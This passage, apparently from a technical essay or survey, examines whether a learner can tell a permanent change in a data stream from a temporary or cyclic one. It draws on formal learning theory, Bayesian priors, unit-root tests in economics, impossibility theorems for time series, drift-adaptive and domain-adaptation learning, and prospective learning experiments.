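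Formal learning theory has an answer that does not depend on vocabulary. It is based on counting mind changes, the times a method abandons one conjecture for another. To fit Goodman's riddle, suppose that the record starts on day 101 and that either B lasts for ever or A takes over for good on some later day. A learner that conjectures "B for ever" until A appears changes its conjecture at most once. A learner that starts by predicting that A will take over on day 300 may need two changes. If B appears on day 300, this learner must at some point move to "B for ever", or it would never reach the truth in the case where B lasts. A can then appear, which forces a second change. Schulte proves that, among methods that reach the truth in every case and as fast as possible, only the natural one, used by the first learner, never needs more than one change.

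The encyclopedia uses this to define simplicity. The first step removes every hypothesis that some finite record could verify. This removes "A takes over on day t" for every t, since the arrival of A would verify it. Only "B for ever" is left, and the hypotheses that survive longest count as the simplest. The ranking depends only on which records fit which hypotheses, so speakers of the C and D vocabulary would agree with it.

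It does not follow that "B for ever" is true, or even likely. The encyclopedia compares a fixed preference for simple hypotheses to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time. Kevin Kelly of Carnegie Mellon University defends Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits, by arguing that it minimises revisions in the worst case. This defence avoids circularity by not assuming that the world is simple, but it therefore cannot establish that a simple theory is true.

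The case for "B for ever" also depends on the set-up allowing few returns to an old regime. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Basic Formal Definitions*, notes that the emerald example assumes away any stream that goes from green to blue and back to green. If we allow every cycle and every finite history, the bound on mind changes disappears. Any record can continue either with B for ever or as a repeating cycle, and a learner that always reaches the truth must eventually conjecture whichever pattern continues. The world can follow one pattern until the learner conjectures it, then switch to the other, and do this any number of times before it settles. Schulte (2001) observes in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* that when no method has a bound, minimising the worst-case number of mind changes no longer favours one method over another.

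### A known limit on the cycle

The learner can become certain if it knows that the change is either permanent or part of a cycle of at most L days. Day 1 was an A, so in a cycle of m days, day m + 1 is also an A. If B holds on every day from 101 to L + 1, no cycle of L days or fewer fits the record, and the change must be permanent. With a limit of 365 days, the learner is certain on day 366. By day 200 it can rule out every cycle of up to 199 days, so the 200-day cycle is the shortest that still fits.

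Schulte describes the same contrast in Goodman's riddle. If there is a last possible date for the switch from green to blue, an inquirer can wait until that date and then know the answer, but if there is no last date, the waiting never ends. Schulte adds that waiting is attractive when the last date is a week away, but much less so when it is twenty years away. An inquirer who instead guesses "green" from the start is right at once if all emeralds are green.

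The exception assumes that A can return only in exact cycles. If A can come up to a week late, the learner has to wait a week longer. If the rule may instead switch at random, the learner can see B on every day up to day L + 1 and still see A the day after.

More generally, Schulte and Juhl report that if only finitely many observations are possible at each step, and the data are bound to settle a hypothesis eventually, then there is a date, fixed in advance, by which they will settle it. Permanence within a horizon is a case of this, with the horizon as the deadline. If A stays away for the whole horizon, an agent can be certain of that only on its last day in service, which is too late to use the answer.

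### Causes and calendars

In practice, people get their limits from knowledge of causes, which rules out some possible worlds. The café owner can ask whether the university has closed or look up next year's term dates, and would learn more from either than from several more summers of sales. If the university has closed and a closed university never reopens, the two-world argument can no longer use a world in which these students return in the autumn.

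But "a closed university never reopens" is itself a generalisation from past cases. However many closed universities have stayed closed so far, this one could reopen next year and refute it. A printed calendar gives the right dates of term only if the university keeps to them. Even the return of summer, which nobody seriously doubts, is predicted from laws of motion that have held in every case anyone has checked. Each appeal to a cause replaces a belief about the café with a belief about something else, and the same argument applies to that belief.

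The replacement is still worth making, because the owner has seen only one summer at one café, whereas the belief about universities draws on many closures over many years, and the belief about the seasons on far more. Kelly holds that a procedure is justified when we can prove that no other procedure could do better. No method can find the truth with a guarantee against error, so it is not a fault in a method that its conclusions may need revising when new evidence arrives. If certainty is the standard, an owner who concludes from the closure that the students have gone, and who reopens the question if they appear in October, has done as well as anyone could. How confident the owner should be in the meantime is a question about probability.

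## What probability and longer records can settle

The café's new owner can decide whether to keep the student menu without being certain that the students will return. A reasonable probability is enough, and the owner can calculate one using Bayes' rule and a prior, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data.

### Ninety-nine days without rule A

In the stream of rules A and B, rule B began on day 101. Rule A could have returned on any of the 99 days from day 102 to day 200, but it did not. The learner gives a prior probability of one half to each of two hypotheses. Under "permanent", A never returns. Under "A may return", A eventually returns on a day decided by chance. As in the two-world argument, the learner sees directly which rule holds each day.

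Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. "Permanent" gave 99 days without A a probability of 1. Let S be the probability that "A may return" gave them. With even prior odds, the probability of "permanent" after the 99 days is

1 / (1 + S).

The value of S depends on the return hazard, the probability that A returns at the next step, given that it has not yet returned. If the hazard is fixed at 1% a day, S is 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, and the probability of "permanent" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A learner that does not know the hazard might treat every value h between 0 and 1 as equally likely. S is then the average of (1 − h)⁹⁹ over these values, which is 1/100, and the probability of "permanent" rises to 0.99.

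A third learner might expect very long waits to be fairly common and put the chance that A is absent for more than n days at 1/√(n + 1). Waits of roughly this kind occur when a hidden quantity moves up or down at random each day and A holds only when the quantity is back at its starting value. For n = 99, S is 1/10, and the probability of "permanent" is 0.91.

| Assumption about A's return | "Permanent" after 99 days | Days without A to reach 0.99 | Days without A to reach 0.999 |
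|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1% a day | 0.73 | 458 | 688 |
| Unknown hazard, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 98 | 998 |
| Chance of a wait over n days is 1/√(n + 1) | 0.91 | 9,800 | 998,000 |
| Any of these, with a zero prior on "permanent" | 0 | never | never |

The record is the same in every row. The learner with the uniform hazard becomes confident quickly because most hazards between 0 and 1 would have brought A back within days. Even a hazard of 5% had less than a 1% chance of leaving 99 days without A. Once the high hazards have become unlikely, each further day raises this learner's confidence less, so the learner with the fixed hazard reaches 0.999 first. The third learner would need about 2,700 years to reach 0.999.

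The prior odds matter too. With the hazard fixed at 1%, a learner that starts at 9 to 1 against a permanent change ends with a 0.23 probability that the change is permanent, and one that starts at 9 to 1 in favour ends with 0.96. A learner that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. A learner that is sure the rules switch at random with a 1% chance each night has ruled out a permanent change, so on day 5,000 of rule B it would still expect A to return in 100 days on average.

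Giving permanence a zero prior does less harm if the hazard is unknown. Suppose a learner rules out permanence but considers all hazards equally likely. After the 99 days, it puts the chance that A stays away for another m days at 100/(100 + m), which is one half for the next 100 days. After 9,999 days without A, the chance for the next 100 days is 99%. As the days without A accumulate, the learner's predictions over any fixed horizon approach those of a learner that believes the change is permanent, even though it still gives permanence zero probability.

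Exact cycles show most clearly that the data rule out shorter cycles, while the prior alone determines how much probability the longer ones keep. The 99 days rule out every cycle of 101 to 199 days, and "permanent" becomes more probable because it gains a share of their probability. But the 1,000-day cycle fits the record as well as "permanent" does, so the odds between them on day 1,000 are exactly the odds the learner chose before day 1.

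### Consistent tests

If A never returns, every learner in the table with a positive prior on "permanent" becomes arbitrarily confident of it as the record grows. An unlimited record might therefore settle whether the change is permanent, even for learners with different priors. Statisticians study this possibility through consistent tests. A test turns a record of n observations into a verdict. It is consistent for a class of processes if the probability of a wrong verdict tends to zero as n grows, whichever process in the class is true.

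The method that declares "A never returns" true until A appears decides that claim in the limit. It is also consistent for the class that contains permanence and every fixed daily hazard h above zero. If A can return, the method is still wrong after n days with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to zero. The convergence is again only pointwise, because no number of days is enough for every hazard. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the method is still wrong 37% of the time after 1,000 days, and with a hazard of 1 in a million, it is wrong just as often after a million days.

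For some wider classes, no consistent test exists at all.

### Lasting and fading shocks

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether recessions do lasting damage. They call an unpredicted movement in a series a shock, and ask whether its effect fades. In the simplest model, each value is ρ times the previous value plus a new shock, so a fraction ρᵏ of any shock remains after k steps. If ρ is 0.99 and the data are quarterly, 67% of a shock remains after ten years but less than 2% after a hundred. If ρ is exactly 1, the series is a random walk and the whole shock remains forever. Economists call a series I(0) if its shocks fade and I(1) if they last, and they also say that an I(1) series has a unit root.

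Whether an old regime returns is a slightly different question. A simple random walk eventually returns to its starting level, after waits like those in the third row of the table, but it has no tendency to move back toward that level. A lasting shock changes the best forecast for every later date, including distant dates for which a fading shock would leave the forecast unchanged.

After influential work by Nelson and Plosser in 1982, many economists concluded that shocks to US output are lasting. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989) disagreed in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, pointing out that the view that shocks last and the view that they fade differ only in how much a shock should change the forecast for the infinite future, which cannot be observed in any finite data set. Researchers had assumed a form for the short-run behaviour of output and deduced the long-run behaviour from it.

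The deduction depended on the choice of model. An ARMA(p, q) model predicts a series from its last p values and its last q shocks. An ARMA(2,2) model of growth in postwar US output made it plausible that shocks were lasting, but adding one term of each kind, to give an ARMA(3,3) model, made them appear to fade. Christiano and Eichenbaum found that neither the data nor economic theory gave grounds for choosing between the models, and argued that the effect of a shock was unknown even five years ahead.

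They also doubted that the answer matters much. A series with a unit root can contain fading shocks as well as lasting ones, and the lasting part can be arbitrarily small. In one model of household behaviour, consumption should vary about 1.8 times as much as income if income has a unit root, and 0.2 times as much if income returns to a trend. The economist Danny Quah split the unit-root series into lasting and fading parts in a way that would make households who could see both behave as in the second case. People therefore need to know how large the lasting shocks are compared with the fading ones, which they cannot infer from the presence of a unit root.

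Stock (1994), in *Deciding between I(1) and I(0)*, offered a procedure that does converge on the right answer as the record gets longer. It removes the trend from a series, takes a running total of what is left, and divides that by an estimate of the series' long-run variability. In long records, the size of the result follows a known distribution if shocks fade and grows without limit if they last. The procedure divides the probability of the observed size under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, then multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, as in the calculation for rule A. The user needs prior probabilities only for "lasting" and "fading". As the record grows, the ratio tends to infinity or zero, so any prior that excludes neither hypothesis leads to the same verdict.

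The procedure can still misclassify records of realistic length. Stock tested it on simulated series of 100 observations, removing a linear trend and using even prior odds. The version that performed best misclassified 12% of random walks and 6% of series of pure noise. When shocks faded by a tenth at each step, it classified them as lasting 73% of the time with 100 observations and 60% of the time with 200. Setting the prior odds at 4 to 1 against lasting shocks, instead of even, raised the share of misclassified random walks from 12% to 38%.

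Applied to 62 annual observations of real US output ending in 1970, the same procedure gave odds of 3.9 to 1 that shocks were lasting. That calculation assumed a single straight trend. When Stock allowed the trend to change slope once, at an unknown date, the odds fell to between 0.85 to 1 and 1.01 to 1, and most of the other 13 series also became uninformative. A series that returns to a trend with one permanent bend looks much like a series in which every shock is permanent.

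### The assumption that separates Stock from Müller

Müller (2008), in *The Impossibility of Consistent Discrimination Between I(0) and I(1) Processes*, proved that if fading shocks are defined more broadly, no test whose verdict is independent of the units of measurement can do what Stock's does. Under the broader definition, shocks fade if the running totals of the series, suitably scaled, come to behave like a random walk as the record grows, as totals of independent noise do. Shocks last if the series itself comes to behave like a random walk. If such a test's chance of detecting a random walk approaches one as the record grows, so does its chance of misclassifying some series with fading shocks.

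The proof builds that series out of the random walk. A random walk can be written as a sum of waves with random weights, and it wanders because the slowest waves have the largest weights. Müller raises the weights of the n slowest waves until they are equally strong on average, as they would be in pure noise. For any fixed n, this rescales only finitely many random weights, so a verdict that becomes certain for the random walk also becomes certain for the altered series. Müller then lets n grow with the length of the record, slowly enough that the verdict stays the same. The altered series then meets the definition of fading shocks, but the test still classifies its shocks as lasting.

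Stock's result is compatible with Müller's because Stock assumes more. Stock starts from the same definition but also requires series with fading shocks to have stable variances and correlations, and requires the estimate of their long-run variability to approach its true value. That estimate uses a chosen number of past steps, and it is right only if the series' long-run behaviour appears within roughly that span. Müller's series does not meet this second requirement because its long-run behaviour appears too late. A consistent test for fading shocks therefore also tests an assumption about how quickly they fade, and if it rejects, either the shocks are lasting or they fade more slowly than assumed.

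The make-up of Müller's series changes with the length of the record, whereas an economist has one series of one length. Müller answers the objection that this makes the series artificial by arguing that, for any large enough record, there is also an ordinary, unchanging series that the test misclassifies with high probability, although its running totals over that record are very close to a random walk. A simpler example, which Müller takes from earlier work, is pure noise plus a tiny random walk. If each step of the walk is a thousandth of the size of the noise, the walk drifts by about 1% of the size of the noise after 100 steps, which is too little to detect, but by about the full size of the noise after a million.

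Müller shows that a test can detect fading shocks with a probability that tends to 1 as the record grows, while wrongly rejecting lasting shocks in only, say, 5% of cases. A long record can therefore support the conclusion that shocks fade, at a known risk of error. No test can do the same for the conclusion that shocks last. The record could not establish permanence under rule A either, although the parallel is loose because the proofs are unrelated.

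### Recognising an old regime

In the calculations for rule A, the learner could see which rule was in force. A learner that sees only examples has to work out whether its current data come from the same process as data it saw before the change. How well it can do this depends on what it may assume about the processes.

A common assumption is that the data are stationary and ergodic. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, calls a process ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every finite pattern settles at a constant as the record grows. A process that tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever is stationary but not ergodic, because the frequency of heads is 1 in some runs and 0 in others. Independent tosses are ergodic, and so is a world that switches between A and B at random. The definition does not limit how slowly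 the frequencies may settle.

If we assume that the sequence of rules itself is stationary and ergodic, we have decided whether a rule will return before seeing any data. When A has a positive probability on one day, stationarity gives it the same probability every day, and ergodicity makes its long-run frequency equal to that probability, so A must hold on infinitely many days. The permanent loss of A therefore has a prior probability of zero. The assumption allows a permanent change only if we apply it separately to the process before the change and the process after it.

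Even then, the learner may be unable to tell whether a regime is new. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, asks whether the same process produced two independent sequences of zeros and ones. No procedure gives an answer that converges to the truth for every pair of stationary ergodic processes, or even for every pair of B-processes, a narrower class made up of finite-memory processes and their limits.

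For any test, the proof constructs a process that prevents the test from settling on a verdict. Two independent runs of this process at first produce only ones, until the test almost always gives the verdict "same". Each run then reaches a hidden switch that is equally likely to point either way. If the two switches differ, one run produces zeros while the other continues with ones, until the verdict is almost always "different". The runs then look alike again until the verdict changes back, and this cycle repeats forever. Both runs come from the same process, so the correct verdict is always "same".

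The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows that the current regime is one of two it has seen before. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, measure the distance between two records by comparing the frequency of every finite pattern, with less weight on later patterns in a fixed list. Given long records of regimes A and B and a new record from one of them, their test picks the closer match. With probability 1, it makes only finitely many errors as the records grow. An agent that has stored data from A and B can thus learn to tell which one has returned. If a third regime is possible, the agent must also decide whether the new record comes from the same regime as its closer match, and that problem has no general solution.

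If a record contains exactly one change point, and the regimes on either side each take up a fair share of the record, Ryabko and Ryabko can estimate where the change happened by choosing the point that makes the two sides most different. However, they cannot decide in general whether there was a change at all. *Nonparametric multiple change point estimation in highly dependent time series* (2012) extends the method to several change points, but under these assumptions it is impossible to guarantee how fast the estimates improve.

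### Predicting without identifying the process

An impossibility theorem also applies to a learner that only needs to predict the next observation well, not to identify the process it faces. For any method of forecasting the probability that the next symbol is a 1, there is a stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 infinitely often. David Bailey proved this in a 1976 thesis, and Boris Ryabko proved it independently in 1988. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a short proof.

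The proof uses a counter that starts at 0 and moves to 1 and then 2. From 2 onwards, a fair coin decides at each step whether the counter goes up by one or back to 0. Observers see only the symbol attached to the current number. The symbol is 0 for the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 for the even numbers from 2 up. The proof chooses the symbols for 3, 5, 7 and so on one at a time to defeat the given method.

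When the counter first reaches 10, the method has to forecast the probability that the next symbol is a 1 without having seen the symbol for 11. With probability 1/2 the counter falls back to 0 and shows a 0, and otherwise it goes on to 11. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2 if 11 shows a 1, and zero if 11 shows a 0. In the proof, 11 shows a 0 if the method's forecast at this moment is 1/4 or above more often than not, and a 1 otherwise. Either way, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 at least half the time. The same construction works at 12, 14 and every later even number, so the errors never stop.

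They do become rare. Starting from 2, the counter needs eight upward steps in a row to reach 10, which happens in one attempt out of 256, and eighteen to reach 20, which happens in about one out of 262,000. Forecasts can therefore be good almost all the time without contradicting Györfi and colleagues' theorem.

Ordinary records can still be useful despite these impossibility results, and the results don't make a permanent change more likely than a temporary one. Each proof takes a given method and constructs a process on which it fails, so a different method might handle that process easily. The results also don't show that such processes are common in practice. Consistent tests of whether two samples share a source exist for narrower classes, such as i.i.d. sequences. One can also test whether a sequence is i.i.d. if the alternative is that it is some other stationary ergodic process. But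 as Ryabko observes in the 2019 book, nobody can test it against "anything else", because that includes a process that produces the observed data with certainty.

A learner can also forecast if it only needs its error to be small on average. Boris Ryabko's 1988 work includes a predictor whose average error over time tends to zero on every stationary source with finitely many symbols, but the guarantee requires the source to be stationary. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process …*, asked whether one predictor could also succeed on every source that some stationary ergodic model predicts well. They showed that these sources include every fixed sequence of zeros and ones, with a different model for each. No single predictor succeeds on all of these sequences, because one can always construct a sequence in which each next symbol is one to which the predictor assigned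 a probability of at most one half, and its average error on that sequence does not tend to zero.

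## Learning to predict a changing distribution

No predictor succeeds on every sequence, so any guarantee for a changing world has to exclude some sequences. Suppose that in the stream of rules A and B, either rule may hold for each new example, regardless of which rules held before. Because the two rules are opposites, every method, including one that ignores the data, is wrong half the time on average across all possible continuations of the sequence of rules.

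A learner therefore needs an assumption about how the distribution changes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) notes that research on non-stationary decision problems generally starts from a specific such assumption, and it identifies a need for algorithms that degrade gracefully when the assumption is wrong.

### Limits on how far a distribution moves

Let Pₜ be the distribution of example t, and let D be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the distributions under rules A and B is 0.9, because the label agrees with the sign of the input 95% of the time under A and 5% of the time under B. The usual restrictions on a stream of T examples are as follows.

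| Assumption | Formula |
|---|---|
| Piecewise-constant regimes | Pₜ₊₁ differs from Pₜ at no more than K − 1 values of t |
| Bounded rate of change | D(Pₜ, Pₜ₊₁) ≤ Δ for every t |
| Variation budget | the sum of D(Pₜ, Pₜ₊₁) over all t is at most V |

The budget is the most general of these, since K regimes use at most K − 1 of it and a bounded rate uses at most (T − 1)Δ. With piecewise-constant regimes, a learner can restart after each change. Its margin of error is then proportional to 1/√n after n examples, so the average margin over a long regime is only about twice the margin at the end.

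If the rate of change is at most Δ per step, old examples are useful but slightly out of date. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) sets out the standard analysis for a learner that trains on the latest r examples. The learner's statistical error, which comes from having few examples, is about √(ν/r), where ν measures the flexibility of the set of candidate predictors. Its drift error, which comes from using old examples, is at most about rΔ. The two errors balance when r is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the total error is then on the order of (νΔ)^(1/3). If ν is 1 and Δ is 0.001, the best window is about 100 examples and each error is about 0.1. If the drift were a thousand times slower, the best window would be about 10,000 examples and each error would be about 0.01.

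This calculation requires Δ, which a learner rarely knows. As *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out, a learner cannot estimate the drift error from only one example of each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids this estimate by starting with the latest example and doubling the window as long as the last r examples and the last 2r examples differ by no more than chance would explain. They prove that its error on the current distribution is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If the data are i.i.d., the algorithm does almost as well as if this had been known in advance.

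On day 200 of the stream of rules A and B, the algorithm would very probably choose the latest 1,024 examples, of which 1,000 follow rule B. That window is good for day 200, but if the stream follows the 200-day cycle, the resulting predictor is wrong 95% of the time on day 201.

None of these restrictions distinguishes a permanent change from a periodic one. A move from rule A to rule B and back to A uses 1.8 of the variation budget, and so does a move from A to B and then to a new rule equally far from B. The restrictions limit the loss from relearning, but they give a learner no reason to store rule A.

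### New inputs without labels

A learner that has inputs from the new regime but no labels for them faces a problem called domain adaptation. It must predict the labels in a target distribution using labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound from earlier work by Shai Ben-David and others. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the source sample grows, the target error is at most the sum of three quantities: the lowest source error that any candidate predictor achieves, the average difference between the two labelling rules, and the total variation distance between the two input distributions. For a predictor trained under rule A and used under rule B, these are 0.05, 0.9 and 0, and their sum equals the error rate on day 101, 0.95. But the learner could not have calculated this bound, because the difference between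 the labelling rules depends on the missing labels.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make up for the missing labels. The first is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, the second is that some candidate predictor has low error on both source and target, and the third is covariate shift, meaning that labels relate to inputs in the same way in both. They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

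They also examined reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target inputs. For some pairs of tasks, reweighting greatly improves the learner's predictions in one task and badly damages them in the other, yet the learner's data look the same in both. As in the two-world argument, the learner cannot tell from the data which case it is in. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples the learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger, although most of those examples can be unlabelled.

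These results apply only while the learner has no labels from the target. In the stream of rules A and B, the ten labels that arrive on day 101 are enough to make a change of rule obvious. Predicting day 201 on day 200 is harder in one respect than domain adaptation, because the learner does not yet have even unlabelled examples from day 201.

### The least that a learner must assume

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) asks which sequences of inputs allow at least one learner to succeed, and whether a single learner can succeed on all of them. The inputs may follow any random process, and each label is a fixed, noiseless function of its input. A learner succeeds if its long-run average loss tends to zero as its training data grow, whatever that function is.

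Whether a learner can predict a changing distribution depends on what it observes after training. An inductive learner fixes its predictor and observes nothing more. A self-adaptive learner continues to see inputs, but not their labels. An online learner sees each label after predicting it. Hanneke constructed one self-adaptive method that succeeds on every process where any self-adaptive method can, and proved that no single inductive method succeeds on every process where some inductive method can. Inductive and self-adaptive learning are still possible on exactly the same processes, and online learning is possible on more.

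Hanneke's condition for inductive and self-adaptive learning is roughly that the inputs must not keep moving into new parts of the input space. For any sequence of sets of inputs in which each set contains the next and no input belongs to all of them, the expected long-run share of time the process spends in the kth set must tend to zero as k grows.

The condition does not directly cover the stream of rules A and B, because the function changes. But if the day is part of the input, the two rules become one fixed function, apart from the noise. Whether the condition holds then depends on how we count days. Calendar dates violate it, because the process eventually enters each of the sets "day 1 or later", "day 2 or later" and so on and never leaves, yet no date belongs to all of them. Every day's inputs are new to the learner, and the function could give them any labels. Days counted within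 a 200-day cycle avoid this problem, because there are only 200 of them and they repeat.

Hanneke also argues that no consistent test can determine whether a process allows learning. The learner has to assume that it does.

### Prospective learning

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, build time into the definition of the task. After t examples, a prospective learner chooses an infinite sequence of predictors, h = (h₁, h₂, …), with one for each time step. Its future loss is the long-run average loss of these predictors on data still to come:

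ℓ̄ₜ(h, Z) = lim sup (τ → ∞) of (1/τ) Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ), summed from s = t + 1 to t + τ.

Here Z is the process that generates the data, and ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1. The "lim sup" is the highest level that the averages keep approaching, so it is defined even if they never settle. The prospective risk is the expected future loss given the data so far, and the Bayes risk is the lowest prospective risk that any learner could achieve with those data.

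Under this definition, a learner cannot ignore whether earlier rules will return, because its future loss depends on it. Suppose that on day 200 it chooses to use the predictor for rule B on every later day. Its future loss is 5% if B is permanent, 14% in the 1,000-day cycle and 50% in the 200-day cycle.

De Silva and colleagues distinguish four scenarios and illustrate each with a coin whose result, 0 or 1, the learner has to predict.

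| Scenario | Example | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent and identically distributed | 1 comes up with probability 0.2 at every step | 0.2 |
| 2. Independent but not identically distributed | 1 has probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps | 0.2 |
| 3. Dependent on the past | each result repeats the last one with probability 0.1 | 0.5, or 0.357 with discounting |
| 4. Dependent on the learner's predictions | the prediction sets the probability that the last result repeats | 0.357 with discounting |

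A learner that always predicts the more common result reaches the Bayes risk in the first scenario but stays at chance in the second. Any fixed prediction that is wrong with probability e at odd steps is wrong with probability 1 − e at even steps, so its average error is one half. The argument also holds when there are inputs, if the labels are reversed at every other step. More data cannot help, because no single predictor does better. A learner that uses one predictor for odd steps and another for even steps reaches the Bayes risk. It needs more data if its design doesn't assume that the two probabilities add up to 1, or that the distribution changes at every step.

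In the third scenario, the present result is less informative about results further in the future, so no predictor beats chance in the long run. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted loss, which gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before. Similarly, in the world where the rules have a 1% chance of switching each night, a learner on day 200 can predict the next day well but cannot usefully predict a day several years later.

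The fourth scenario is meant to cover problems in which predictions affect the data. In the example De Silva and colleagues ran, however, the probability of a repeat was 0.1 after either prediction, so predictions had no effect and the Bayes risk was the same as in the third scenario.

### The theorem and its finite family

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to choose a predictor: take the one with the lowest average loss on past data. Prospective empirical risk minimisation applies the same rule to sequences of predictors from a class Hₜ that grows as data accumulate. In practice, this means training a neural network as usual with time as an extra input. De Silva and colleagues prove that, for a finite family of processes, the method's prospective risk converges to the Bayes risk under two conditions.

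1. Consistency: the expected gap between the lowest risk in Hₜ and the Bayes risk tends to zero.
2. Uniform concentration: for each sequence in Hₜ, compare its future loss with an estimate from the past, namely the highest of its average losses over the first m examples, for m between uₜ and t. The largest gap in the class has an expected value of at most γₜ. As t grows, γₜ tends to zero and uₜ to infinity.

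Consistency requires the designer to include the right pattern, or ever closer approximations to it, among the candidates. Under uniform concentration, every candidate's past performance becomes a reliable guide to its future performance.

On day 200, the candidates "B forever from day 101" and "a 200-day cycle" both have a past error of about 5%. Whichever is true, the other has a future loss of 50%, so γₜ is at least about 0.45 if the class contains both. The condition allows this, because γₜ only has to approach zero eventually. But the class must not include long cycles too early, or there would always be some candidate that fits the past but has a high future loss.

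The restriction to a finite family of processes matters because the theorem guarantees a single waiting time after which the learner is probably close to the Bayes risk, whichever process in the family is true. An infinite family may have no such time. Suppose rule A holds for the first m days and rule B for the next m, after which either B lasts forever or the rules keep alternating every m days. If m can be any number, 2m can exceed any proposed waiting time. By day 2m, the permanent and periodic worlds have produced the same record, and any predictors chosen then will have a long-run error at least 22 percentage points above the minimum in one of them.

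De Silva and colleagues therefore conclude that their method can learn a cycle of unknown length "if the period T is bounded". If the learner knows the period, it can split the problem into T separate problems, each using data from a single point in the cycle. They show that the number of examples required grows at most in proportion to T. In the 200-day cycle, a learner that treated each day separately would have only ten examples for each by day 200.

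### Experiments on short cycles

De Silva and colleagues tested the method on an artificial stream similar to the one with rules A and B. The correct label was the sign of the input for 20 time steps and the opposite sign for the next 20. They also built streams from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). These streams cycled through four tasks, changing every 10 steps. The tasks used overlapping groups of image classes, and each task renumbered its classes, so the same image could have different correct labels at different times.

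The comparison methods did not receive the time as an input. Follow-the-Leader trained on all past data, online gradient descent updated a network at every step using the last eight examples, and Bayesian gradient descent is a continual learning method for streams without marked task boundaries. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5 on the artificial stream and 0.742 on the image streams. The prospective learner's error approached zero on the artificial stream and fell steeply on the image streams, while the other methods did far worse.

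The test favoured the prospective learner in one respect. To measure prospective risk, De Silva and colleagues froze each method at time t and applied it to all later data, although online methods are designed to keep updating. When these methods kept learning, their errors rose sharply at many task switches. An online learner that recovers within a few steps might be good enough if regimes are long, but not if the world changes every ten steps.

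Knowing the time helped only when the process depended on it. In one experiment the tasks switched at random, but the probabilities governing the switches changed every 10 steps. The prospective learner again approached the Bayes risk, and the methods that weren't given the time did not. When the switching probabilities were the same at every step, a fixed predictor could achieve the Bayes risk, and both Follow-the-Leader and the prospective learner approached it.

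*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the artificial task with a switch every 10 steps. A network that trained repeatedly on its stored data reached the lowest possible error after about 250 examples, while one that saw each example only once, as it arrived, needed nearly ten times as many. The prospective learner also worked on irregular data, in which some time steps had no example and others had several. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees, learned the pattern faster than the neural network when they also received the time as an input.

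### Sines, powers and the length of the cycle

A designer has to choose how to present time t to the network. De Silva and colleagues used d numbers, the sine and cosine of πt/i for each i from 1 to d/2. Bai and colleagues compared these inputs with the powers t, t², t³ and so on, using both the periodic stream and a stream with a steady trend. In the second stream, two clusters of inputs, one for each label, moved upwards together, so the boundary between the labels kept rising.

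Sine and cosine inputs did best on the periodic stream, where powers of t failed. Powers of t did best on the trend, and the network with sine and cosine inputs fell behind. A sine wave with the same period as the stream has the same value at the same point in every cycle, so the network can reuse what it learned in earlier cycles, but a wave cannot represent a quantity that rises forever. Powers of t can represent the rise, but they keep growing, so their values don't indicate when an earlier situation has returned.

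What a learner predicts after the 200-day record depends on how its input represents time. Suppose one learner receives a wave that alternates between 100 positive days and 100 negative days, while another receives the day number. The first can fit the record with "rule A when the wave is positive, otherwise rule B", and the second with "rule A up to day 100, then rule B". Both are wrong on 5% of past examples. On day 201 the wave turns positive again, so the first learner returns to rule A, while the second keeps using rule B from then on.

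The sine and cosine inputs also limit how long a cycle the network can easily represent. The pair with frequency π/i repeats every 2i steps, so the longest period among d inputs is d steps. De Silva and colleagues set d to 50, and the cycles in their artificial and image streams both lasted 40 steps, so the inputs already included a wave with exactly the right period.

No single input has a period of 200 steps, but a network could in principle construct a 200-step cycle from the waves of 40 and 50 steps, which realign every 200 steps. All 50 inputs together repeat only after about 54 billion steps. Still, the designer's choice of inputs makes cycles of up to 50 steps much easier to find than longer ones. To make the 200-day cycle equally easy to find, the designer would need at least 200 inputs and a reason for stopping at that number.

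### Agents and language models

An agent that acts may have to move before a change happens, whereas a forecaster can wait for it. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, placed an agent on a track of seven cells with two food patches three cells apart. Food appeared at the patches alternately, on a fixed schedule, and then dwindled. The best policy is to leave a patch before its food runs out and reach the other as its food peaks. Standard reinforcement learning methods that did not receive the time as an input never found this policy, however long they ran. Versions that received the time found it, but took orders of magnitude longer than the paper's new method, which needed 20 steps after a warm-up of 200. The environment was simple and its rewards strictly periodic, and the supporting theory does not yet establish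 how many examples an agent needs.

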